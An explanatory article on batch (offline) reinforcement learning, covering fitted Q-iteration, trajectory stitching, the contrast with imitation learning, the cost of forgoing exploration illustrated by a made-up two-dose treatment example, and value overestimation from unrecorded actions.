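# Batch reinforcement learning: learning to act from fixed records, without exploration

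## What is batch reinforcement learning?

Batch reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from a fixed set of records of past decisions and their outcomes, without trying any actions itself while it learns. Most researchers now call it offline reinforcement learning. The records may come from a hospital, a power grid, a fleet of robots or a website. People or other systems made the recorded decisions, and the program tries to learn to make better ones.

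In ordinary reinforcement learning, a decision-making program called an *agent* learns by trial and error. It acts in an *environment*, observes what happens, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts. Sometimes it takes an action in order to learn what that action does, which is called *exploration*. In a board game or a simulator, a bad action does almost no harm, but elsewhere it can do a great deal. A central bank, for example, cannot try out different interest-rate schedules to see which one suits the economy (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026). In medicine, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, rule out treating patients with a partially trained program. But central banks and hospitals already have long records of what they did and what resulted.

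### States, actions and values

The standard mathematical model for reinforcement learning is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of *states* $s$ (the situations that can occur), a set of *actions* $a$, a rule $T(s'|s,a)$ that gives the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a distribution over starting states, a *reward* function $r(s,a)$ that scores each step with a number, and a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the model assumes the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the system reached that state.

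A *policy* $\pi(a|s)$ is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Anyone who follows a policy from some starting state produces a *trajectory*, a sequence of states, actions and rewards. The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later ones counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 three steps from now adds 7.29 to the return. The agent's goal is a policy with the highest possible expected return.

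Most of the methods below work through *Q-values*. The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ from then on. It obeys the Bellman equation:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T(\cdot|s,a),\; a' \sim \pi(\cdot|s')}\big[\,Q^\pi(s',a')\,\big]$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next state, $a'$ is the action the policy takes there, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over $s'$ and $a'$, weighted by their probabilities. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next action.

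If the agent takes the best action at every later step, instead of the one that some given policy prescribes, the average over $a'$ becomes a maximum:

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T(\cdot|s,a)}\big[\,\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\,\big]$$

Choosing the action with the highest $Q^*$ value in each state gives an optimal policy. The equation has exactly one solution, which we can approach from any initial guess by repeatedly putting the current guess into the right-hand side and taking the result as the new guess. Each pass multiplies the largest remaining error by at most $\gamma$. However, the average over $s'$ requires the transition probabilities $T$, which are unknown in most practical problems. People instead have examples of transitions that took place.

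### From a hospital stay to a batch

The *batch* is a fixed set of such examples:

$$\mathcal{D} = \{(s_i, a_i, r_i, s'_i)\}_{i=1}^{n}$$

Each of the $n$ tuples holds a state, the action taken there, the reward that followed and the next state. The *behaviour policy* is whatever chose the actions. It may be a computer program that chooses actions with known probabilities, or two hundred doctors with different habits, whose policy nobody can write down. Levine and colleagues' definition allows the behaviour policy to be unknown. *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning* (Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel, 2005) likewise makes no particular assumption about where the tuples come from, so they can be taken from one long trajectory or many short ones.

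*A value-based deep reinforcement learning model with human expertise*, for example, turns the stays of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction of the body to infection, into tuples by dividing each stay into four-hour steps. The state consists of 37 features, including vital signs and personal information. The action is a pair of doses, one of intravenous fluid and one of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Each dose falls into one of five bins (zero, or one of four quartiles), so there are 25 possible actions. The reward during the stay is based on the change in the SOFA score, a clinical measure of organ dysfunction, and a final reward depends on whether the patient is alive after 90 days.

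Under this scheme, a patient record that runs for 24 hours from eight in the morning gives six tuples. In the first, $s$ is the set of measurements at eight, $a$ might be "second fluid bin, no vasopressor", $r$ reflects how the SOFA score had changed by noon, and $s'$ is the set of measurements at noon. The noon measurements then serve as $s$ in the second tuple. The sixth tuple ends the stay and includes the reward for survival or death. The tuples from all patients together form the batch. The recorded action is whatever the clinicians did, as *Supervised-actor-critic reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing* states for its own setting, so the clinicians are the behaviour policy.

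The tuples depend on the researcher's choices as much as on the medical record. *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care* sorts patients' measurements into 750 clusters and treats each cluster as one state, with two more states for survival and death. *Development of a Reinforcement Learning Algorithm to Optimize Corticosteroid Therapy* treats each day as one step, with five levels of corticosteroid dose as the actions and a reward related to death in intensive care. The same ward would yield quite different batches under these schemes. The choice also limits what any policy can do later, since a policy with one-day steps, for instance, cannot recommend changing the dose at noon.

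### Fitted Q-iteration

*Fitted Q-iteration*, named by Ernst and colleagues, carries out the repeated-guess procedure for $Q^*$ on a batch without using the transition probabilities. It needs the tuples and a regression method, which is any technique that learns from examples to predict a number from some inputs. Fitted Q-iteration works as follows.

1. Set $\hat{Q}_0(s,a) = 0$ for every state and action.
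2. In round $N$, compute a target for every tuple in the batch: $y_i = r_i + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat{Q}_{N-1}(s'_i, a')$.
3. Fit the regression, with the pairs $(s_i, a_i)$ as inputs and the targets $y_i$ as outputs. The fitted function is $\hat{Q}_N$.
4. Go back to step 2 with the new function, or stop. The final policy takes, in each state, the action with the highest $\hat{Q}_N$.

In the first round, every target equals the recorded reward because $\hat{Q}_0$ is zero, so $\hat{Q}_1$ predicts the immediate reward. $\hat{Q}_2$ accounts for two steps, $\hat{Q}_3$ for three, and so on. The inputs stay the same in every round, and only the targets change. From the second round on, each target includes a Q-value estimated by the previous fit. Updating one estimate towards a target that contains another estimate is called *bootstrapping*.

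The Bellman equation averages over possible next states, but each target uses only the recorded next state $s'_i$. A single target can therefore mislead. For example, a patient may happen to recover on a dose that usually harms. But regression normally estimates the average target for given inputs, so these chance outcomes even out wherever the batch has enough similar tuples.

How many rounds does it take? Ernst and colleagues give a bound on how far the policy after $N$ rounds can fall short of the optimal return:

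$$\frac{2\,\gamma^N B_r}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

$B_r$ is the largest absolute value a reward can have. If $B_r = 1$ and a shortfall of 0.1 is acceptable, the formula gives 73 rounds for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 1,215 for $\gamma = 0.99$, so problems in which distant rewards matter more need many more rounds. The bound assumes that each round computes its Q-function exactly, which a regression on finite data will not do. It is therefore a guide to when further rounds are pointless, not a guarantee for the fitted policy.

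Ernst and colleagues used ensembles of decision trees for the regression. A tree splits the space of states and actions into boxes and predicts a single number in each, typically the average of the targets that fall there. When the trees chose their splits completely at random, the sequence $\hat{Q}_1, \hat{Q}_2, \dots$ was guaranteed to converge. A variant whose splits depend partly on the targets performed consistently better, but without that guarantee. Later work mostly replaced the trees with neural networks and kept the same loop.

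The maximum in step 2 covers every action available in the next state, but the batch may contain no example of some of those actions in that state or any similar one. The regression still returns a value for these unobserved state-action pairs. Ernst and colleagues present this as the purpose of the fit, which is to carry information over to pairs missing from the data. However, nothing in the batch can confirm these values, and errors in them, called extrapolation error, are the main problem with the approach.

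### What makes the approach attractive

Batch reinforcement learning is appealing partly because the records already exist. Hospitals keep treatment histories whether or not anyone plans to learn from them, and companies keep logs of conversations between their staff and customers. Levine and colleagues draw a comparison with image and speech recognition, where progress came from training on ever larger datasets. Reinforcement learning that must gather new experience for every new policy cannot benefit from such datasets in the same way.

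The other part is that a policy learned from a batch can be better than anything in the batch. Suppose a warehouse robot has made two recorded trips from the loading dock to a storeroom, both through the same junction. On trip A it took the north aisle to the junction (2 minutes) and then the ramp (9 minutes). On trip B it took the south aisle (6 minutes) and then the lift (3 minutes). The reward for each step is minus the number of minutes, and $\gamma$ is 1 to keep the arithmetic plain. The two trips make a batch of four tuples, and fitted Q-iteration works on them like this:

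| Recorded step | Reward | Target, round 1 | Target, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip A: dock, north aisle | −2 | −2 | −2 + max(−9, −3) = −5 |
| Trip A: junction, ramp | −9 | −9 | −9 |
| Trip B: dock, south aisle | −6 | −6 | −6 + max(−9, −3) = −9 |
| Trip B: junction, lift | −3 | −3 | −3 |

With so few states, the regression can be a lookup table. A third round changes nothing. The resulting policy takes the north aisle and then the lift, arriving in 5 minutes, compared with 11 for trip A and 9 for trip B. The gain comes from the second round, when the maximum in the target for the north aisle is the value of the lift from trip B rather than the ramp that followed on trip A.

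The usual name for this is *stitching*, which *Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines as combining partial segments of different trajectories into new ones that the dataset does not contain. According to the paper, earlier offline algorithms mostly relied on the Bellman update to stitch trajectories implicitly, as in the table. *Batch mode reinforcement learning based on the synthesis of artificial trajectories* (Fonteneau, Murphy and colleagues, 2012) points out that $n$ recorded transitions can be assembled into $n^T$ sequences of length $T$. The robot's four transitions give 16 ordered pairs, although only four of those pairs lead from the dock to the storeroom.

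Stitching relies heavily on the Markov assumption, which requires states that look alike in the data to be alike in every respect that affects what happens next. Suppose the north aisle is steep and drains the robot's battery, but the recorded state doesn't include the battery level. A robot that arrives at the junction from the north may then be unable to do what the robot from the south did, which would make the 5-minute trip in the table impossible. With many continuous measurements, two trajectories will also hardly ever pass through exactly the same state, so in practice the learned function has to treat similar states as interchangeable.

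Some evidence suggests that stitching helps in larger problems. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) trained an offline method on recorded solutions to scheduling problems, including randomly generated ones. The paper argues that a dataset of practical size is unlikely to contain a complete optimal schedule, but may contain useful single decisions scattered among many poor ones. When the researchers drew several schedules from the learned policy, it matched or beat the best of the policies that had produced the data, for all four sources of data. The paper calls these results consistent with stitching. That wording seems appropriately cautious, because a policy that only learned to avoid the worst decisions could also outperform its sources.

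Levine and colleagues imagine combining records from different tasks in the same way. In their example, a kitchen robot that has cooked one soup with onions and meat and another with carrots and cucumbers could perhaps learn from those records alone to make soup with onions and carrots.

Some methods that learn from a batch cannot stitch well. Decision transformers, for example, treat trajectories as sequences, much like text, and predict the next action from what came before and the return the user asks for. *DaCe-DT* (2026) describes how this can fail when one trajectory starts well and ends badly and another does the reverse. If the user asks for a high return that no trajectory reached from the current state, the request lies outside the data, and the model may follow the worse path. This could happen with the warehouse robot if the user asked for a 5-minute trip when the batch held only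 trips of 9 and 11 minutes.

### How it differs from imitation

*Imitation learning* instead copies the recorded decisions. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, trains a model to predict the recorded action from the state. It uses $s$ and $a$ but ignores $r$ and $s'$, so it cannot tell a good decision from a bad one.

On the robot's batch, behavioural cloning would learn to choose between the north and south aisles with equal probability, and likewise between the ramp and the lift at the junction. The average trip would last 10 minutes, the same as the average of the two recorded trips. Copying only the faster trip would reduce this to 9 minutes, but copying whole trips cannot reduce it to 5. To achieve a 5-minute trip, the learner has to compare actions by what followed them, which requires rewards and next states.

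However, batch reinforcement learning can lose good behaviour that simple imitation would preserve. Fonteneau and colleagues observe that even when nothing in the environment is random and the batch contains an optimal trajectory from the starting state, a policy built on a fitted value function may fail to reproduce that trajectory. Fitting uses data from some states and actions to estimate the values of others, which can distort the values along the optimal trajectory. If the records come from an expert whom nobody expects to beat, copying is the safer choice. Batch reinforcement learning is for records that leave room for improvement. To do better than the behaviour policy, it must act differently, so it must estimate what would have happened under courses of action that nobody took.

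### Four settings that look alike

Several kinds of reinforcement learning store data and learn from it repeatedly, and they are easy to confuse. Levine and colleagues show how they differ by writing Q-learning as a single loop. In each round, the agent takes $S$ steps in the environment, adds the transitions to a store, and then makes $G$ updates to its Q-function from that store.

In *online learning*, the agent learns from data as its own behaviour produces them. Classic Q-learning is the extreme case, with a store of size one and $S = G = 1$. It uses each transition for one update, then discards it. Many online methods are also *on-policy*, meaning the data must come from the policy that the agent is currently improving. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives PPO, a widely used algorithm, as an example.

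*Off-policy* methods lift that restriction and can learn from actions that another policy chose. They can therefore keep old transitions in a *replay buffer* and use each one many times, as the deep Q-network (DQN) does. At any moment the buffer looks like a batch, full of tuples from policies the agent no longer uses. But $S$ is still above zero, because the newest policy keeps acting and adding transitions to the buffer.

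*Growing-batch learning* does the same thing in large, separate rounds. *Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) describes a process in which a fixed policy collects a batch of data in each round and may change before the next. Nobody can correct the policy until the round ends, so a bad one does harm throughout, and exploration requires care. The harm is greater if the size of the next batch depends on how well the policy did, as it might for a service that loses customers, and the data they would have provided, when it performs badly.

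In *pure batch learning*, $S$ is zero. The store holds the entire batch from the start and never changes, and the policy acts in the environment only after training has ended. This is what people normally mean by batch or offline reinforcement learning. Code that uses a replay buffer can run in this setting if the buffer is filled with the records and $S$ is set to zero. Levine and colleagues mention this recipe and add that not all methods of this kind are effective without further interaction.

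The field's names have caused some confusion. Fonteneau and colleagues trace the field to 1996 work on least-squares methods for estimating the return of a policy. Ernst and colleagues later used the term "batch mode" because their algorithm takes a set of transitions of any size and produces its policy in a single step, whereas an online algorithm produces a sequence of policies as transitions come in. In deep learning, however, "batch" also came to mean the few examples used for a single update, more precisely called a *mini-batch*. To a deep learning reader, "batch reinforcement learning" could therefore suggest a method that uses some data, updates its model and then collects more. Researchers added the qualifiers "pure" and "growing" early on to clarify the term, and some wrote "fully off-policy" instead.

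Levine and colleagues chose "offline" in 2020 expressly to avoid the ambiguity. Laroche and Tachet des Combes had already used the term a year earlier for the case of a single batch. "Offline" has since largely replaced "batch", though both are still used, as in the title of McGill University's 2025 course lecture, *Batch / Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

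## Why can the agent not explore, and what does it lose?

The first reason a batch learner cannot explore is that the definition of the problem excludes it, even where new records would be easy to collect. In *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020) tested batch algorithms on a small grid world and four miniature Atari games. Trying an action in these environments takes almost no effort, but the algorithms still had to learn only from fixed records.

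People accept this restriction because trial and error is dangerous, expensive, slow or against the rules in many settings. The restriction is part of the definition of batch reinforcement learning, so it remains even if those obstacles change. For example, a hospital that would never let a program experiment on its patients may still run a clinical trial and add the results to its records. The training procedure then receives a larger batch, but it still cannot collect more data itself.

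Levine and colleagues treat exploration as outside the scope of the algorithm. If the records contain no example of the decisions that lead to high rewards, the learner may have no way to discover those decisions. The algorithm cannot fix this, so they assume that the records are good enough.

### Three places where trials are hard

The sepsis records have 25 possible pairs of doses. A program that explored them would eventually give a mildly ill patient the largest dose of vasopressor just to see what happened. The patient could die, and the full result would take three months because part of the reward depends on whether the patient is alive after 90 days. Levine and colleagues expect clinicians to find it hard to let even a fully trained policy treat a patient.

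A car that learned by trial and error how small a gap in motorway traffic is too small to merge into would learn from near misses and collisions, and the people in the other cars have not agreed to take part. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, let a half-trained program steer a car, but only in the racing game Super Tux Kart. Researchers who work on real cars often train a policy in a simulator and then transfer it to the road. People have to design these simulators by hand, so Levine and colleagues saw the popularity of this approach as a sign of how weak offline methods still were in 2020.

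Learning by trial is less risky for robots, since a robot arm that misses a cup does little harm, and Levine and colleagues concede that it may be quite feasible there. But a home robot would need enough practice at every skill to cope with every kitchen it might meet. QT-Opt, a 2018 system they describe, learned to grasp objects from about 500,000 logged attempts. If each attempt took half a minute, one arm would need about 174 days of continuous work to repeat them. Even after learning from all those attempts, the policy improved considerably with further practice on the robot.

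### How trying an action corrects its value

Suppose an online learner rates action A at 8 and action B at 4. B's rating is correct, but A is worth only 2. The learner picks A because its rating is higher, and receives 2. If each trial moves the rating halfway towards the result, A's rating drops to 5 after one trial and to 3.5 after two. From then on the learner picks B. Over the two trials of A, it received 4 points fewer than it would have from B.

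Now suppose a batch learner starts with the same ratings and has no record of A. Nothing during training can lower A's rating of 8, so the finished policy takes A and loses 2 points every time. Levine and colleagues explain that in ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent tries an action it wrongly rates as good and observes that it is not. A batch learner can try the action only after training, when it can no longer learn from the result.

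*DisCor* (2020) calls this process "corrective feedback" and warns that it can fail even online, where the agent can gather new data. Methods that bootstrap compute their targets from estimates that may themselves be wrong. If the agent's behaviour rarely produces the data needed to correct those estimates, trying the action again can leave the error in place.

Picking the highest-rated action also corrects only ratings that are too high. If A is worth 8 and the learner rates it at 2, the learner will keep choosing B and never correct its rating of A. That is why online learners sometimes take actions that do not look best.

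### The two-dose example

A made-up treatment problem shows what the agent can lose when an action is missing from the records. Every outcome is certain, and there is no discounting. On admission, a patient receives either a drug, which gives a reward of 6 and ends the treatment, or fluids, which give 0 and lead to a second state. There, a low dose of another medicine gives 5. A high dose is also possible, but no clinician in the records gave one.

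Half the patients received the drug. The other half received fluids and then the low dose, so the clinicians averaged 5.5. However many patients there are, the batch holds only three different tuples:

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | Drug | 6 | End |
| Admission | Fluids | 0 | Second state |
| Second state | Low dose | 5 | End |

Suppose two worlds differ only in the reward for the high dose, which is −10 in world 1 and +10 in world 2. The clinicians' habits produce the same batch in both. Given the same batch, an algorithm will compute the same policy, or choose each policy with the same probability if it uses random numbers. No algorithm can therefore tell the worlds apart, even with records from a million more patients who received the same treatments.

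The best policy in world 1 is the drug for everyone, which gives 6. In world 2 it is fluids and then the high dose, which gives 10. Suppose the learned policy chooses the high-dose path with probability $p$ and the drug otherwise. (The low-dose path is never worth choosing, because the drug gives 1 more in both worlds.) The expected returns and the losses against the best policy are:

$$\text{World 1:}\quad -10p + 6(1-p) = 6 - 16p, \qquad \text{loss} = 16p$$

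$$\text{World 2:}\quad 10p + 6(1-p) = 6 + 4p, \qquad \text{loss} = 4(1-p)$$

As $p$ rises, the loss grows in world 1 and shrinks in world 2. The larger loss is therefore smallest when the two are equal, at $16p = 4(1-p)$. This gives $p = 0.2$ and a loss of 3.2, so no policy learned from this batch can guarantee a smaller loss.

| Probability of the high-dose path | Return in world 1 | Return in world 2 | Larger loss |
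|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 6.8 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | −2 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | −10 | 10 | 16 |

However, $p = 0.2$ is hardly a sensible prescription. In world 1 it would bring the average patient 2.8, far below the 5.5 that the clinicians already achieve. Giving everyone the drug yields 6 in either world, half a point more than the clinicians, although it may fall 4 short of the best policy. We would choose $p = 0.2$ if we judged a policy by how far it could fall short of the best one, and the drug for everyone if we judged it by its own worst result. The policy with $p = 0.2$ is also an odd experiment, because one patient in five receives the high dose, but in the pure batch setting the policy does not change in response to their results.

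### What one trial would cost, and whom

Because outcomes are certain, giving one patient fluids and then the high dose would be enough to show which world it is. In world 1, that patient would end up with −10 instead of 6, a loss of 16. In world 2, that patient and every later patient would each gain 4 compared with the drug.

If nobody tries the high dose, the patients in world 1 lose nothing, but each patient in world 2 loses 4. After four patients, the total loss in world 2 equals the possible loss of 16 from the trial, and after 1,000 patients it is 4,000.

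These sums don't show who bears each loss. One identifiable patient bears the loss of 16 and gets nothing in return, while later patients benefit from the knowledge. The loss of 4 falls on every later patient in world 2, and none of them can know that a better treatment existed. Consent forms and ethics committees protect the patient in the trial, but no such approval is needed to keep giving later patients the drug. Real outcomes also vary from patient to patient, so a real trial needs many participants and can harm more than one.

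### Why optimism suits only the learner that can try

Many online learners follow a rule called *optimism in the face of uncertainty*. They treat an action that they know little about as if it were as good as it could plausibly be. For a choice among several actions, *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) writes this as picking the action $k$ with the highest value of

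$$\text{estimate}_k + \alpha \cdot \text{uncertainty}_k$$

where $\alpha > 0$ sets how much the uncertainty counts. Pessimism, which the paper recommends when no exploration is possible, replaces the plus sign with a minus.

In the two-dose example, an optimistic online learner would assume that the high dose gives 10 and try it on the first patient. In world 2 the assumption is correct. In world 1 the learner observes −10, lowers the value and gives the drug from then on. An online learner that assumed the worst would never try the high dose, so it would never find out that it lived in world 2. For a batch learner, the optimistic assumption goes straight into the final policy with nothing to check it. Over 1,000 patients the total losses are:

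| Learner | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Online, optimistic | 16 | 0 |
| Batch, optimistic | 16,000 | 0 |
| Batch, never gives the high dose | 0 | 4,000 |

According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), optimism leads the learner away from the actions in its data, while pessimism keeps it among them. The 4,000 in the table is the loss from pessimism. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) acknowledges that a pessimistic policy avoids actions the data covers poorly, even when their true value is high.

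An inequality from Buckman and colleagues explains why ratings that are too high do more damage than ratings that are too low. Let $f(x)$ be the true value of a choice $x$ and $\hat f(x)$ its estimated value. Let $x^*$ be the best choice and $\hat x$ the one with the highest estimate. Then, for a finite set of choices:

$$f(x^*) - f(\hat x) \;\le\; \min_x \Big( [f(x^*) - f(x)] + [f(x) - \hat f(x)] \Big) + \max_x \big( \hat f(x) - f(x) \big)$$

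The minimum is small if at least one good choice has an estimate that is not much too low, whereas the maximum is small only if no choice has an estimate that is much too high. In world 1, a learner that rates the high-dose path at 10 overestimates it by 20, so the bound on its loss is 20, and the actual loss is 16. In world 2, a learner that rates the path at −10 underestimates it by 20, but the bound is only 4 because the drug is still available and correctly rated. Buckman and colleagues add that most real problems have many bad policies and few good ones, so a policy that is rated highly because of an error is probably bad.

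This argument for caution has limits. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) studies a single choice among $k$ actions, each with at least one recorded result. It compares rules that pick the action with the highest value of average result plus $\alpha/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of times the action appears in the batch. A rule is optimistic if $\alpha$ is positive, neutral if it is zero and pessimistic if it is negative. In the worst case over all problems with given counts, all three kinds come within a logarithmic factor of the best possible result.

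The rules do differ on particular problems. If the frequently recorded actions include a good one, the pessimistic rule will choose it. If they are all bad, it will still choose one of them, and the optimistic rule will do better by choosing an action with few records. Xiao and colleagues compared bounds on the two rules' losses, assuming that chance decides which actions have plentiful records. With ten actions, three of them well recorded, their formula gives pessimism the better bound in at least 99% of cases. With only two actions, the guaranteed share falls to half. These figures compare bounds, not actual losses, but simulations with 100 actions confirmed that either rule can do better. The analysis does not cover the high dose, which has no records.

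Averaging over possible worlds also gives a different answer from assuming the worst one. For one-step decisions, *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) proves that taking the action with the highest expected reward given the data minimizes average loss, so pessimism cannot improve on that choice. Suppose someone assigns probability $q$ to world 2 in the two-dose example. The high-dose path then has an expected return of $10q - 10(1-q) = 20q - 10$, which exceeds the drug's 6 only if $q$ is above 0.8. The batch provides no evidence about $q$, because both worlds produce the same records. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as pharmacology or another hospital's experience.

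### When every recorded action is correct

Lack of interaction can hurt a learner even if the records contain no bad decisions. Suppose an expert made every recorded decision, and a program learns to imitate the expert. In states like those in the records, the program picks a wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$. How many mistakes will it make over $H$ steps once it acts on its own?

Levine and colleagues cite earlier work by Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell, which found that a program trained on an expert's records can make up to the order of $H^2\varepsilon$ mistakes over $H$ steps, where $\varepsilon$ is its error rate in states the expert reached. With $H = 50$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is 25 mistakes. At every step there is a small chance of a mistake that takes the program into a state the expert never reached. The records do not show what to do there, so the 1% error rate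 no longer applies and the program may go wrong at every remaining step. It has about $H$ chances to enter such a state, and each can lead to up to $H$ mistakes.

With interaction, the bound falls to the order of $H\varepsilon$, or half a mistake in 50 steps. Ross and colleagues achieve this with an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train a policy on the expert's trajectories.
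2. Let this policy act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states, and add the answers to the data.
4. Train again on all the data, and return to step 2.

The error rate now applies to the states that the program itself reaches. In a hospital, however, step 2 would mean letting a half-trained program treat patients, which batch learning is supposed to avoid. The advantage over plain imitation also depends on whether the expert can repair mistakes. The program's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most $uH\varepsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When a mistake is irreversible, $u$ can grow with $H$, and the advantage may disappear.

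The 25 mistakes are an upper bound, and many problems will produce fewer. Ross and colleagues also cite a formula for tasks in which a program predicts a sequence, using each output to predict the next. For the same 50 steps and 1% error rate, the formula gives 9.4 mistakes, still nearly 19 times as many as with interaction. Levine and colleagues point out that these bounds concern imitation, not batch reinforcement learning, and offer them as a warning about distribution shift.

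The usual lesson from these bounds is that imitation from records needs a number of trajectories that grows with the square of their length. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, reply that it often doesn't. They train with the *logarithmic loss*, which means choosing the policy that gives the recorded actions the highest probability, instead of the one with the fewest wrong predictions. For an expert who always takes the same action in the same situation, they prove that with probability at least $1 - \delta$

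$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $J$ is the expected return, $\pi^*$ the expert's policy and $\hat\pi$ the learned one. $R$ is the largest possible total reward, $|\Pi|$ the number of candidate policies and $n$ the number of recorded trajectories. The length $H$ does not appear directly in the bound. If each step can give a reward of up to 1, then $R = H$, so going from 50 steps to 100 doubles the bound, whereas the older analysis would quadruple it. They also prove that no method can improve on this linear growth for all sets of candidate policies, even with interaction.

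This is consistent with the figure of 25. The proof uses the probability that the program and the expert disagree at least once in a trajectory. They pass through the same states until they first disagree, so this probability is the same whether we follow the expert or the program. With an error rate of 1% over 50 steps, it can be as high as 0.5. Each trajectory with a disagreement can contain up to 50 mistakes, which again gives an average of up to 25 mistakes per trajectory. The older bound therefore still holds for a given $\varepsilon$. Foster and colleagues change the estimate of how much data the program needs, because with the logarithmic loss the probability of any disagreement falls in proportion to $1/n$, without an extra factor of $H$.

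The result holds only if the expert's policy is among the candidates and the policy uses the same parameters at every step. If it has separate parameters for each step, the number of candidates grows with $H$, the quadratic growth returns, and DAgger can help again. If the expert acts partly at random, the number of trajectories needed can grow with $H^2$ even when the other conditions hold, and interaction doesn't remove that growth in general. Clinicians who have different habits and react to things missing from the records would probably violate more than one of these conditions.

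Foster and colleagues met the first condition in their experiments by giving the imitator the same kind of neural network as the expert. They also scaled the rewards so that the total stayed the same at every trajectory length. Longer trajectories did not noticeably increase the loss in a simulated walking task or an Atari game. They did increase it in a task that required closing brackets in the right order, because longer sequences needed a more complex expert.

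Interaction can still help a great deal when the program can visit states the expert would not. Foster and colleagues construct a problem in which one state reveals which of two candidate policies the expert follows. The expert never visits that state, so it is missing from the records, and DAgger does not direct the learner there. A learner that deliberately goes there identifies the expert's policy in a number of attempts that does not depend on $H$, while the loss of any offline method can still grow with $H$. They call the construction somewhat contrived, but in the two-dose example a trial of the high dose would likewise supply the missing information.

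## What goes wrong when an ordinary algorithm learns from a fixed batch?

Fitted Q-iteration and other ordinary Q-learning methods go wrong on a batch because their target, $r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat Q(s',a')$, takes a maximum over all actions, including those never recorded in the next state. When the maximum falls on one of these actions, its guessed value can spread to state-action pairs that are well recorded.

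### One update with a missing action

In the two-dose example, no patient received the high dose in the second state. Suppose the batch also includes patients in other states who did well on high doses. A regression that gives similar inputs similar values might then guess 8 for the high dose in the second state. The update for fluids uses this guess:

$$y = 0 + \max(5, 8) = 8$$

| Recorded pair | Target from recorded actions only | Target with the guess |
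|---|---|---|
| Admission, drug | 6 | 6 |
| Admission, fluids | 5 | 8 |
| Second state, low dose | 5 | 5 |

Half the patients received fluids, so this pair is as well recorded as any in the example, yet its value is now 3 too high compared with the best recorded treatment. The algorithm therefore ranks fluids, valued at 8, above the drug, valued at 6. The finished policy gives every patient fluids and then the high dose, which earns −10 in world 1, whereas the clinicians averaged 5.5.

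The training error gives no warning. The fitted values can match all three targets exactly, because one of the targets is itself wrong.

A guess of 3 would have done no harm, because the maximum of 5 and 3 is 5. Fluids would keep their value of 5, and the policy would choose the drug. Because the target uses the maximum, it mostly excludes guesses that are too low but includes those that are too high.

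### Why the maximum picks the luckiest error

The same thing happens when every action has some records but the estimates are imprecise. Suppose that all $m$ actions in a state are equally good, and that each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$. Each estimate is right on average, but the largest of them is not. The formula in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives its expected error as

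$$s \cdot m \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\Phi(x)^{m-1}\,\phi(x)\,dx$$

where $\phi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability of a value below $x$. The result is about $1.54s$ for 10 actions and $1.97s$ for 25, the number of dose pairs in the sepsis records. If the estimates for those 25 pairs are typically off by 2 points, the maximum will be almost 4 points too high on average. The excess is smaller when one action is clearly better than the rest, because a lucky error is then less likely to change which estimate comes out on top.

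The highest estimate can be too high even when the errors are not independent or normal. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), van Hasselt, Guez and Silver proved that if the errors in the estimated values of $m$ equally good actions add up to zero and their average square is $C > 0$, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$. With two actions and errors of +1 and −1, it is too high by exactly 1.

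They also showed that gaps in the data can cause overestimation even without noise. For each of ten equally good actions, they fitted a separate polynomial to the action's exact values at a handful of states, leaving out two neighbouring states. The highest of the ten fitted curves lay above the true value almost everywhere. A more flexible polynomial matched the given values perfectly but had larger errors in the gaps, so the overestimates grew.

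In practice, some values are overestimated more than others, which can change the ranking of actions and make the policy worse. A uniform excess would leave the ranking unchanged. The drug in the two-dose example ends the treatment, so its target contains no maximum and stays at 6. Fluids lead to another decision, so their target includes the regression's highest estimate there, which may be too high. An ordinary algorithm can therefore favour courses of treatment that lead to situations the records cover poorly.

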